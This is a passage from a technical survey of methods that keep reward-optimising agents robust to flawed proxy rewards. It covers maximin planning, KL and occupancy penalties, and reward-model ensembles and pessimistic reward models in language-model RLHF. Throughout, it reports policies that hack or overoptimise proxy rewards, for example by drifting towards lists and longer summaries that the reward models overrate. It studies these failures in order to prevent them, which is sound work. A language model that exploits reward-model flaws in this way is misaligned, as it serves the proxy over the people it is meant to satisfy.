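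Most of the penalty on the short route comes from the dirt steps it saves, because the dirt weight is as uncertain as the lava weight in this candidate set. Setting a separate limit on each weight's error fixes this. If the dirt and target weights are certain and the lava weight can be off by 20, the worst-case gains are −17 for the short route and −2 for the long one. These are the worst scores from the original table minus the training run's 4 points.

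If ρ is at least as large as every proxy weight, the set includes a reward that gives 0 to everything, so no plan can have a positive worst-case gain. The robot then keeps to familiar behaviour if the map allows it.

Gadot and colleagues' formula has the same form, but it measures how far the agent's occupancies are from zero, so it spreads out the agent's visits. If the formula instead measures their distance from a reference policy's occupancies, it encourages the agent to go where that policy goes.

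### What a KL penalty protects against

Many training methods penalise an agent for departing from a reference policy π₀. A common penalty is the KL divergence, the average of log(π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)) over the actions the agent takes, scaled by a factor λ that sets the penalty's strength. Designers often add such a penalty to stabilise training or encourage exploration, but it also makes the agent plan for a worst-case reward.

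Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove this for any convex penalty on occupancies. They imagine an opponent who changes the reward to minimise the agent's best achievable score, but incurs a penalty for moving away from the original reward. The agent's best penalised score equals the lowest sum of that achievable score and the opponent's penalty. The policy that achieves this penalised score is also optimal for the reward the opponent chooses, which plays the same role as the least favourable candidate in maximin.

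Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, turn the opponent's cost into a set of allowed rewards. If Δ(s, a) is the amount taken off the reward for action a in state s, the KL penalty protects against every change that satisfies

Σₐ π₀(a|s) exp(Δ(s, a) / λ) ≤ 1 in each state

Under any reward in this set, the agent's score is at least its penalised score under the original reward. The worst change for a policy π is Δ(s, a) = λ log(π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)), which reduces the reward most for the actions that π favours most compared with π₀.

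For example, suppose the reference policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, the agent takes the first one 90% of the time, and λ is 1. The worst change lowers the reward for the first action by 0.59 and raises the reward for the second by 1.61. The agent loses 0.37 on average, which equals its KL penalty.

Under this condition, the opponent must balance cuts with increases, and the average cut under the reference policy can't be positive. No reward in the set can therefore make the reference policy score worse than it does under the proxy. Other policies can score worse, but the cut for a single action is always less than λ log(1/π₀(a|s)). For an action that the reference policy takes once in a million times, this limit is about 14λ, so the set can include a lava penalty of 20 only if λ is about 1.45 or more.

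The protection also depends on what the reference policy does. Brekelmans and colleagues give an example in a grid world with a reward of 5 for picking up a pill and −1 for stepping in water. Their reference policy chooses every direction equally often, which makes the KL penalty equivalent to an entropy bonus for random behaviour. When the agent is next to the goal, the worst-case reward is lower than the original for reaching the goal and higher for moving towards the water. A stronger penalty protects against larger changes in the reward, but it also makes the agent move more randomly, so it steps in the water more often.

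### Rewards that correlate with the proxy

A penalty on actions can be small even when the agent ends up somewhere very different. If a robot turns off the usual road once and then drives as the reference policy would, it is penalised only for that turn, even if it spends the rest of the run somewhere the reference policy rarely visits. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), therefore penalise differences in occupancy. In their experiments, this improved the true reward in every environment. Penalties on actions were hard to tune in some environments, where they either failed to prevent reward hacking or left little room for improvement.

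They measure the difference with the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ_ref(s, a) − 1

The χ² divergence is 0 if the agent behaves exactly like the reference policy. It is 3 if the agent spends all its time on things that take up a quarter of the reference policy's time, and divides its time among them in the same proportions as the reference policy does. Occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO) maximises the proxy score minus a multiple of √χ².

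Liu and colleagues make the same assumption about the proxy but plan for the worst reward consistent with that assumption. They rescale the proxy to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference policy's behaviour. Their candidates are all the rewards that, over the same behaviour, have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r with the proxy. The reference policy scores 0 under every candidate, so it serves as the baseline.

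Every candidate then has the form

R = r R_proxy + √(1 − r²) Z

where Z can be any reward with mean 0 and variance 1 that is uncorrelated with the proxy over the reference policy's behaviour. If g is the agent's average proxy reward after rescaling, the first part contributes rg. The lowest average that Z can give the agent is −√(χ² − g²), where subtracting g² removes the part of the change in behaviour that lines up with the proxy. The worst-case score is therefore

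r g − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²)

Liu and colleagues prove that the agent's true improvement over the reference policy is at least this large, measured in standard deviations of the true reward. The proof requires that the true reward is in the set and that the agent never does anything the reference policy never does.

Suppose g = 1 and χ² = 3. At r = 0.9, the worst-case score is 0.9 − 0.436 × 1.414, or about 0.28, so the agent is sure to improve on the reference policy. At r = 0.4, it is 0.4 − 0.917 × 1.414, or about −0.90, so the agent should follow the reference policy. The worst-case score is zero at about r = 0.82.

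More generally, a policy with a positive proxy gain beats the reference policy in the worst case exactly when g is greater than √(1 − r²) √χ². ORPO's objective gives the same condition when the penalty strength is set to its theoretically recommended value. The same policies therefore count as better than the reference policy under both methods, and only the ranking of those policies differs.

### Where the reference policy never goes

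The correlation, mean and variance are all measured under the reference policy, so they don't constrain the reward in a state that this policy never visits. A candidate can assign any reward there, however low, so an agent with any chance of entering such a state has no lower limit on its worst-case score. If the reference policy never drives on lava, Alice's robot must never do so either, whatever r is. For the same reason, the robot would have to avoid a pot of gold that the reference policy never reaches.

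States that the reference policy rarely visits are almost as restrictive. If the policy enters a state once in a million steps, a very low reward there hardly affects the variance, so at r = 0.4 that reward can be about 900 standard deviations below average. The KL penalty for an equally rare action is far milder, at most about 14λ.

Both methods usually estimate how the agent's occupancies differ from the reference policy's by training a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Liu and colleagues found that the original ORPO code barely trained this network. In their traffic test, its loss stayed at about 1.4, the level expected from random guessing. Longer training brought the loss below 0.2 and halved the time ORPO spent on state-action pairs that the reference policy never visited.

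### Tests in five environments

Liu and colleagues tested the methods on five problems with a known flaw in the proxy:

- **Traffic:** self-driving cars merge onto a highway, and the proxy rewards speed instead of short commutes.
- **Pandemic:** the agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
- **Glucose:** the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient, and the proxy measures the cost of treatment instead of the health risk.
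- **Tomato:** the agent waters plants in a grid world, and the proxy gives a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- **Language model:** a small reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

The reference policies for the first three imitate existing controllers or recorded strategies. In the table, the first number is the true reward and the second is the worst-case score. The reference policy scores 0 on both.

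| Environment | ORPO | ORPO, better trained | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 / −19,600 | 10.3 / −13,500 | 12.7 / −268 | 16.5 / −11,900 |
| Pandemic | −1.04 / −5,310,000 | 1.18 / −4,460,000 | 1.25 / −63 | 3.65 / −682,000 |
| Glucose | 6,000 / −27.5 | 6,300 / −8.8 | 6,300 / −1.7 | not tested |
| Tomato | 6.28 / −1.51 | 4.00 / −1.09 | 4.56 / −1.37 | not tested |
| Language model | 8.30 / −1.84 | not tested | 5.38 / −0.10 | not tested |

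Max-min had the best worst-case score in every test except Tomato, where the better-trained ORPO did slightly better. This often meant a lower true reward, and ORPO's was higher in Traffic, Tomato and the language-model test. In Pandemic, ORPO did worse than the reference policy, which counts as reward hacking under Liu and colleagues' definition, while max-min did better. In the language-model test, both methods improved the true reward more than an ensemble of five reward models did.

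The worst-case scores leave out state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits, because any policy that visits one would otherwise have an infinitely bad score. This excludes the cases most like the lava. Liu and colleagues report the time spent on such pairs separately, and max-min does better on this measure. In Traffic, max-min spent no detectable time on them. In Tomato, it spent about a third as much time on them as the better-trained ORPO. For that difference to outweigh ORPO's better score on familiar pairs, the lowest possible reward would have to be below about −13,500 standard deviations. In Pandemic and Glucose, the discriminator found no unfamiliar pairs for any method, but it may have failed to detect them.

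A bigger problem is that all the worst-case scores in the table are negative. The reference policy guarantees 0, so a planner that really maximised the worst-case score would never return a policy with a score of −268. Three of the agents began training as copies of the reference policy. Liu and colleagues prove only that training approaches a point where small changes to the policy no longer help, which may be far from the best policy. Max-min improved the true reward in all five tests, but the theorem didn't guarantee this. As a simple safeguard, a designer could keep the reference policy whenever the new policy's worst-case score is below 0.

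### Choosing the correlation

People usually don't know the correlation, r, between the proxy and a reward they can't observe. Liu and colleagues tried nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, and say they kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case score. This gave 0.3 for Traffic, 0.7 for Pandemic, 0.9 for Glucose, and 0.4 for both Tomato and the language model.

This way of choosing r is questionable because each policy's worst-case score comes from the candidate set for its own r. For any policy with a positive proxy gain, a higher r gives a better worst-case score, even if the policy stays the same. The choice of 0.4 for Tomato also doesn't match the stated rule, since six other values had better worst-case scores. It makes more sense if the choice also took unfamiliar pairs into account, because the agent visited them least at 0.4. True reward was also highest at 0.4, but a designer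 wouldn't be able to see that.

The choice of r matters a great deal. Across nine values of r in Traffic, Pandemic, Glucose and Tomato, max-min earned more true reward than the reference policy in only 13 of 36 cases. ORPO did so in 15, although it was tested over only a narrow range of penalty strengths. In Traffic, max-min beat the reference policy only at r values of 0.3 and 0.4. A low r should make the agent more cautious and keep it close to the reference policy, but at 0.1 the true reward fell from −1,004 to −1,428 on the environment's own scale. This again suggests that training failed to find the cautious policy the formula should produce.

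Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a moderate value if nothing is known about r, because training at 0.3 to 0.4 held up best when they varied r in the Traffic and Tomato evaluations. In Pandemic and Glucose, however, policies trained at those values earned less true reward than the reference policy. Where possible, it is better to have people score a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, estimate the correlation from those scores, and plan with the lower end of the confidence interval. If the policy has a positive proxy gain, the guarantee still holds when the true correlation is higher. Liu and colleagues also suggest minimising the largest regret across all values of r, but they didn't test this.

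### Limiting the candidates to known features

Worst-case scores in the millions come from candidate reward functions that penalise rare behaviour in ways no designer would want. Liu and colleagues' linear version excludes many of these by allowing only weighted sums of known features, with no negative weights. It keeps the same requirements for the mean, variance and correlation.

Against these candidates, linear max-min had worst-case scores of 0.20 in Traffic and 0.65 in Pandemic. These are the only positive worst-case scores in the main results, so the linear max-min policy should beat the reference policy under every candidate in the set. The general max-min policy scored −0.06 and −1.11 against the same candidates.

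The advantage depends on having the right features. Liu and colleagues repeated the evaluation with the true reward's features, which include commute time in Traffic and political cost in Pandemic. The linear policy's scores fell to −0.12 in Traffic and −0.17 in Pandemic, while the general policy's didn't change. In Pandemic the linear policy still did better than the general one, but it was no longer guaranteed to beat the reference policy. The worst candidate reward in Pandemic put a weight of 0.97 on political cost, which the proxy had left out. This could help a designer notice the omission, but only if political cost is already on her list of possible features.

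Liu and colleagues also sampled 1,000 sets of weights at each level of correlation and averaged the policies' scores. The general max-min policy had the highest average and the smallest spread over a wide range of correlations, while the linear policy did best near the correlation it was trained for. These averages suggest that the general policy's caution is useful against more than just extreme candidates.

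### Constraints learned from demonstrations

Uncertainty about what is forbidden can also keep an agent close to familiar behaviour. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) consider people who pursue different goals but obey the same unknown rules. For example, drivers at a junction may turn left or right, but all avoid crashes. Each rule limits a weighted sum of a policy's average features.

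If two demonstrations obey such a limit, any mixture of them does too, because the mixture's total lies between theirs. The agent can therefore safely use any policy whose average features are a mixture of the demonstrated ones. These policies form the convex hull of the demonstrations, which Lindner and colleagues prove is the largest set certain to be safe. Any policy outside it breaks some possible limit that all the demonstrations obey.

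Suppose one demonstration has eight steps on dirt and none on grass, and another has two on dirt and two on grass. A policy that averages five steps on dirt and one on grass is allowed because it is an equal mixture of the two. Five steps on dirt and none on grass isn't allowed, even though it looks less harmful. It would break a possible rule that the dirt steps plus three times the grass steps must total at least eight. Both demonstrations satisfy that rule, though a person would dismiss it as absurd. The agent also stays off lava, because no mixture of these demonstrations contains any.

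With the distance penalty, the agent can leave familiar behaviour if the proxy gain is large enough, but when restricted to the convex hull, it must stay inside however high the reward is outside. More varied demonstrations make the hull larger. Lindner and colleagues prove that if the demonstrators act optimally for varied linear rewards, the agent eventually does as well as one that knows the rules.

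In grid-world tests, the method consistently produced safe policies and approached the best safe score as the number of demonstrations grew. None of the methods based on inverse reinforcement learning learned safe policies. In a driving simulator, the agent learned from left and right turns and then had to drive straight on. It stayed safe and scored well with about 200 demonstrations. When the safe set was small, the planner sometimes failed to find any policy inside it, and the car stopped before the junction.

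The guarantee assumes that every demonstration is safe and that the features capture what matters. Averages can also hide dangerous behaviour. If the only feature is average speed, a car that alternates between 0 and 100 km/h looks the same as one that drives at a steady 50. Lindner and colleagues' method uses average features. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023), which also represents constraints as a convex set of features, judges that method unsuitable for its own test environments.

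## Ensembles of reward models in language-model training

Nobody can write down a reward function for good answers to every possible question, so developers of language models often learn one from people's choices. They first train the model to imitate example answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model r to these comparisons. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer y₂ to answer y₁ for prompt x is

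σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An answer that scores 1 point more than another should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 3 points more should win 95%.

The reward model then serves as the proxy for the true reward. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, usually with the PPO algorithm, training changes the language model to write higher-scoring answers, while a KL penalty keeps it near its starting point. Both methods tend to find answers that the reward model overrates. As optimisation continues, the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward often peaks and then falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

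### Several reward models from the same comparisons

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained with different random seeds or different data. Each member is a candidate reward, since each fits the comparisons about equally well. (Some ensembles instead contain the preferences of different people. Disagreement then isn't a sign of error, and more data won't remove it.)

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much candidate reward models differ. They trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, then made five reward models from each copy. At the largest size, the 25 reward models predicted people's choices between summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 16 summaries, they agreed 57% of the time if they came from the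 same copy of T5 and 40% of the time if they came from different copies.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the plain mean R̄ of the members' scores with two more cautious rules. One uses the lowest score for answer a to question q:

R_min(q, a) = min over i of Rᵢ(q, a)

The other subtracts a multiple λ of the variance among the k members:

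R_var(q, a) = R̄(q, a) − λ (1/k) Σᵢ (Rᵢ(q, a) − R̄(q, a))²

Suppose three members score two answers as follows.

| Answer | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Mean | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 12.7 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.7 |

The mean favours A and the lowest score favours B. The variance penalty also favours B once λ is above 1/12.

The variance penalty can reject an answer because one member scores it much higher than the others do. Suppose a third answer scores 6, 5 and 13. No member scores it below B, and its lowest score is higher than B's lowest. But its variance is 12.7, so at λ = 0.5 its penalized score is 1.7, compared with 4.7 for B.

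The minimum over the ensemble, like maximin for Alice's robot, depends on where each reward model's zero lies. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't determine this, because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Eisenstein and colleagues set the constant by adding a small penalty to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

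### What the 2023 experiments found

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true reward. They labelled pairs of answers with it and trained five much smaller reward models on the labels, each with 44 million parameters in most tests. All five had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

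With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles' final true reward was higher than the average for a single reward model, by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, using the mean of the ensemble's rewards still led to overoptimisation, but using the minimum or the variance penalty didn't.

With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which substantially reduced performance. With noisy labels, the variance among the ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximised the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty. Maximising the mean had evidently pushed the language model towards answers that only some members overrated.

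This was a favourable test for ensembles because the randomly flipped labels didn't train all five members to reward the same bad feature. Human annotators may have consistent biases, such as a preference for longer answers, which every member could learn.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and continuing a helpful dialogue. They built some ensembles of five reward models from different copies of T5 and others from a single copy. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the selected answer to one from the starting model. These results are for ensembles with the largest members, choosing among 64 candidate summaries or 32 candidate replies.

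| Scoring rule | Summaries, one copy | Summaries, five copies | Dialogue, one copy | Dialogue, five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Lowest score | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |
| Single reward model | 85.3% | – | 77.9% | – |

Every ensemble beat the single reward model, and using different copies of T5 helped under every rule. The lowest score never beat the mean here, although it did slightly better for summaries with the smallest ensemble members. Similarly, in a later experiment by Wang and colleagues, planning for the worst-case score did worse than ordinary training.

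The larger reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles, so it could have made some of the same mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model as the judge, they found more reward hacking in the reinforcement-learning runs.

### Errors that all the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for patterns that the language model's output developed during reinforcement learning. In the dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of both the answers people preferred and those they rejected. After training against the ensemble, about half of the language model's answers were lists. Its summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. In the third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Training against individual reward models from the ensemble produced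 the same patterns, so using the ensemble did not prevent them.

The members of an ensemble can all make the same mistake because they learned from the same comparisons. For example, people slightly preferred longer summaries, and every member could learn to reward length. The comparisons contained no summaries as long as those the language model later wrote, so the members couldn't learn from them where the preference should stop. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ensembles often underestimate their uncertainty far from the training data because the members extrapolate in the same way.

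Suppose member i's score is the answer's true quality q, plus an error c that all the members share, plus an error uᵢ of its own. The lowest score is then

min over i of (q + c + uᵢ) = q + c + min over i of uᵢ

Taking the minimum score across the ensemble guards against the reward models' separate errors, but it doesn't remove c, the error they all share. Penalizing variance doesn't remove c either, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the variance.

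Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the members' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all members share. If three members all give an answer 8 points, its quality may be 8, or it may be 3 with a shared error of 5. Distinguishing these cases requires outside evidence, such as a check of whether a maths answer is correct.

Adding members doesn't help much either. If the members' errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, the mean of J members is as accurate as the mean of

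J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Afrin and Shihab estimate that their panels of four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of members would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be higher, because they measured errors against another reward model, and any mistake it made looked like an error shared by all four members.

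In a test on 120 maths problems, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and an ensemble of five reward models scored them. Ranking the answers by their lowest score selected a correct answer for 13 problems, and ranking them by their mean score did so for 12. For 44 problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct. The difference between the two rules is far too small to favour either, and the test covered only one task and one weak language model.

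Ensembles need extra memory and computation, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out. For large ensembles, this encourages designs that may make shared errors worse. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) proposes one shared network with a separate final layer for each member, and uses the lowest of the members' scores. These members have few ways to differ because they share almost the whole network. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles with small trainable additions throughout the network resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that differed only in the final layer.

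### When the best-fitting reward chooses badly

The theoretical case for pessimism doesn't rely on random seeds to produce disagreement. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jiao and Jordan give an example with four answers, in which the true reward weights the first feature by −1 and the second by 0.1.

| Answer | First feature | Second feature | True score |
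|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | yes | no | −1 |
| 3 | no | no | 0 |
| 4 | no | yes | 0.1 |

People compare answers 1 and 2 many times, but answers 2 and 3 only once. That single comparison has a 27% chance of favouring answer 2, although answer 3 is better. If it does, the best-fitting reward gives the first feature a positive weight, and the agent chooses answer 1 or 2, both of which are at least 1 point worse than answer 4. More comparisons of answers 1 and 2 can't correct this, because they only give information about the second feature.

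The pessimistic method keeps every set of weights in a region around the best-fitting weights ŵ, large enough to contain the true weights with high probability. An answer with features φ then has a lowest score, relative to a reference answer with features v, of

ŵ·(φ − v) − f √((φ − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − v))

Here f is the size of the region, and Σ summarises how the features differed in the comparisons. The square root is large when the data contain little information about the difference between an answer and the reference. With answer 3 as the reference and 1,001 comparisons, the square root is about 1 for answer 4 but about 32 for answers 1 and 2.

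If the region contains the true weights, the lowest scores of answers 1 and 2 are at most −0.9. Answer 3 scores 0, so the agent chooses either answer 3 or answer 4 and loses at most 0.1. With more comparisons of answers 1 and 2, the second weight becomes more certain and the agent settles on answer 4.

An ensemble trained with five random seeds would fail here because the fitting problem has a single best solution. All five members would learn the same weights, so taking the minimum of their rewards would lead to the same mistake as using one reward model. The pessimistic method succeeds because it also includes weights that fit the data slightly less well.

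The guarantee covers linear rewards with known features and is useful only if the comparisons give enough information about a good answer. Zhu, Jiao and Jordan note that their method may not be usable directly with a neural network, and suggest approximations, including penalties that keep the language model near its starting point.

### Training a reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, bring this idea to neural networks with a method called PET. Instead of training several reward models and hoping that one gives a bad answer a low score, they adjust a single reward model to minimise

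J(π_r, r) − J(π_ref, r) + β L(r)

Here π_r is best-of-n sampling with reward model r, π_ref is a reference policy, and L(r) measures how badly r predicts people's choices. Training lowers r's scores for the answers π_r selects, relative to its scores for the reference policy's answers, while β limits how far r can depart from the human comparisons.

Experiments tested PET on summarizing Reddit posts, using models with 1 billion parameters. A language-model judge compared each summary with one written by a person.

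| Reward model used with PPO | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| PET | 36.0% | 40.8% |

PET prevented the collapse that followed when PPO maximised the ordinary reward without a KL penalty. But its best result was only 0.6 points better than the ordinary reward model with the penalty, so the main gain was that the policy could move further from the starting model. PET had a clearer advantage in writing positive continuations of film reviews, a task where the true reward was known. It scored 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty.

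PET could in principle lower the score of an answer that every member of an ordinary ensemble overrates. For instance, lists were equally common among preferred and rejected dialogue answers, so a reward model could penalise lists and still predict those preferences almost as well. Xu and colleagues didn't test for such shared errors, and their guarantee assumes the set of possible reward models includes the true reward.

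*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies a pessimistic ensemble to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each trained model in the ensemble implies a reward for an answer, based on how much more likely it makes that answer than the reference model does. These rewards are determined only up to a constant for each prompt, so the method centres each member's scores for the prompt before taking the lowest.

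*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead penalises answers that are unlike the language model's typical output. This doesn't depend on reward models disagreeing, so it can catch an error they share if the overrated answer is unusual. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) target biases such as length and style directly in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, by breaking the reward into a small number of non-negative factors. They report less overoptimisation than with strong baselines.

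## When caution stops the agent from acting, and softer rules

In the Lavaland tests, all the unfamiliar terrain was dangerous, so the robot lost little by avoiding it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this won't always be the case, because a risk-averse robot avoids potentially good things, like a giant pot of gold, as well as bad things like lava.

If we remove the long route from the three-route example, the robot chooses between the short route, which scores −13, 7 or 27 depending on the lava weight, and staying put, which scores 0. Their lowest scores are −13 and 0, so maximin picks staying put. If the true lava weight is +20, the robot misses 27 points. Randomising doesn't help, because taking the short route with probability p has a lowest score of −13p.

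Maximin still ranks both plans, and the robot would cross the lava if staying put scored −14 under every candidate reward function. Freezing means only that the default ranks highest, so a car whose default is to keep driving freezes by continuing to drive.

### When the default always wins

Suppose the candidate set contains a reward R and its negative, −R, and the default scores 0 under every candidate. A plan's score is a weighted sum of rewards, so reversing the sign of every reward reverses the sign of the score:

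J(π, −R) = −J(π, R)

For any plan, at least one of these two scores is 0 or less. The plan's worst case across the whole set is therefore also 0 or less, so no plan can beat the default. This also holds for plans that randomise. The two rewards don't need to be the same size, because R and −R/100 also give scores with opposite signs.

Alice's three candidates agree about dirt and the target, so they aren't complete opposites. The short route gains a known 7 points and takes one step on lava. If the lava weight can be anything from −w to +w, the route's worst score is 7 − w, which is negative when w is above 7. If there is no detour, the robot then stays where it is.

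A known gain can therefore make up for a limited amount of doubt. But in an open world most plans involve many unfamiliar things, and the doubts add up. Suppose a trip has a known gain of 7 and passes eight unfamiliar objects, each worth either −1 or +1. The trip's worst possible score is −1, so the robot stays put. If the eight values are independent, and −1 and +1 are equally likely, the trip turns out worse than staying put in only one of 256 cases.

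Experience doesn't necessarily end the freezing. Suppose the robot has a thousand trips to make and a single crossing would reveal the lava weight, so it could cross once and then decide whether to continue. It would lose 13 points if the weight is −20, but gain 7,000 if it is 0 and 27,000 if it is +20. Under maximin, the robot rejects the experiment because the lowest total is −13, whereas under minimax regret it would accept. Alice's robot can't even learn this way. It doesn't observe its true reward, so it could cross the lava a thousand times without finding out how Alice feels about it.

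### Evidence that fits opposite rewards

Whether the set contains opposite rewards depends on what the robot assumes about people. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any planner, we can define an opposite planner that treats each reward as p would treat its negative:

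(−p)(R) = p(−R)

It follows that (−p)(−R) = p(R). Someone who wants the opposite of R but consistently acts against her own wants behaves exactly like someone who wants R and pursues it sensibly, so observing her in more environments can't show which she is.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't settle it either, since the second explanation only adds a couple of minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They argue that some absurd explanations are simpler than the sensible one. In one, the person wants nothing and would behave the same way under any reward. In another, she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does. Describing either one takes little more than describing her behaviour, while a sensible explanation also has to describe her mistakes. The argument is partly informal, because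 a program's length depends on the programming language.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which no amount of observation can supply. For example, if a contestant in a spelling bee gets a letter wrong, swears and blushes, the observer could assume that embarrassment is a sign that she failed at something she wanted to do.

Inverse reward design makes an assumption of this kind when it gives β a positive value. On the lawn where Alice's proxy sent the robot round the grass, β = 1 gave odds of 7.4 to 1 in favour of candidate A, which prefers going round. A β of −1 would mean that Alice tends to write proxies that work badly, and the odds would be 7.4 to 1 in favour of candidate B. If the robot thought both values of β equally likely, it would learn nothing about the grass from her proxy.

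*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a related result about agents whose reward signal may be wrong. In the paper's example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower breaks its sensor and produces the highest possible reading.

Suppose each state's true reward can be anything from 0 to 1, and the readings can contain any kind of error. Every world then has a mirror image, in which each state's true reward is 1 minus the original and different errors produce the same readings. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals available in the first world, and G the total that the agent gets there. Its regret is M − G in the first world and G − m in the mirror image. These add up to M − m, so at least one is at least half of M − m. So no policy's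 worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst possible policy.

The robot could bake cakes instead of standing in the shower, but it can't rule out that the cake readings are the false ones. The theorem also applies to staying put, because that is a policy too and does badly in some possible world. In the freezing proof, the default is safe only because we gave it a score of 0 under every candidate reward function.

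To get a more useful result, Everitt and colleagues assume that the readings are correct in certain safe states, such as the lab where the robot was built, and wrong in at most a fixed number of other states. Even then, a Bayesian agent that tries to correct for the errors can have close to the highest possible regret. But a similar limit would help the robot on its trip past eight unfamiliar objects. If at most two of them can be bad, the trip's worst possible score is 7 + 6 − 2 = 11 instead of −1.

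### Unanimity and inertia

Economists have studied a similar reluctance to act. Like Gilboa and Schmeidler, Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, considers a person who has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. This person prefers one option to another only if its expected value is higher under every distribution. Often neither option passes this test, so the two are incomparable. Bewley adds an inertia assumption that the person keeps to the status quo unless she prefers the alternative.

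The same rule works with candidate rewards in place of distributions. A robot that is staying put will accept the long route, which is 2 points better under every candidate, but refuse the short route, which is incomparable with staying put. An accepted plan becomes the new status quo, so the order of the offers can affect which plan the robot ends up with. Suppose one plan scores 1 and 8 under two candidates, another scores 8 and 1, and the status quo scores 0 under both. The robot accepts whichever plan it is offered first and then refuses the other.

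Maximin doesn't always produce this inertia. Suppose the status quo scores 0 under one candidate and 10 under the other, and an alternative scores 1 and 2. Maximin switches to the alternative because its lowest score is 1 rather than 0, but Bewley's rule doesn't, because the switch loses 8 points under the second candidate. If the status quo has the same score under every candidate, the two rules leave it in exactly the same cases.

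Bewley argues that inertia is consistent with rationality but isn't required by it. Choosing an option that is incomparable with the status quo would be just as rational. Unanimity alone therefore doesn't keep Alice's robot out of the lava. No other plan beats the short route under every candidate reward function, so a robot without inertia could reasonably take that route.

Inertia does prevent the agent from losing money through a cycle of trades, though. Someone who moves freely between incomparable options could pay a little to switch from A to B, then from B to C, then from C back to A, and end up with A again but less money. With inertia, she switches only if the new option is better under every distribution, which rules out such a cycle. Bewley also thinks inertia could explain why people often pass up new investments that are hard to evaluate.

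In a later paper, *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences*, Bewley (2011) relates the size of the set to a person's degree of uncertainty aversion. In a standard regression model, the estimates from the whole set have the same properties as a confidence region. Someone who follows the rule is therefore a little like a researcher who acts only on statistically significant results. If the estimated gain from a change is 2 with a standard error of 1.5, the 95% interval runs from about −0.9 to 4.9, and she keeps to the status quo. Four times as much data would narrow the interval to between about 0.5 and 3.5, and she would make the change. Alice's robot can't escape its inertia this way, because it receives no data about the value of lava.

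### When the default does harm

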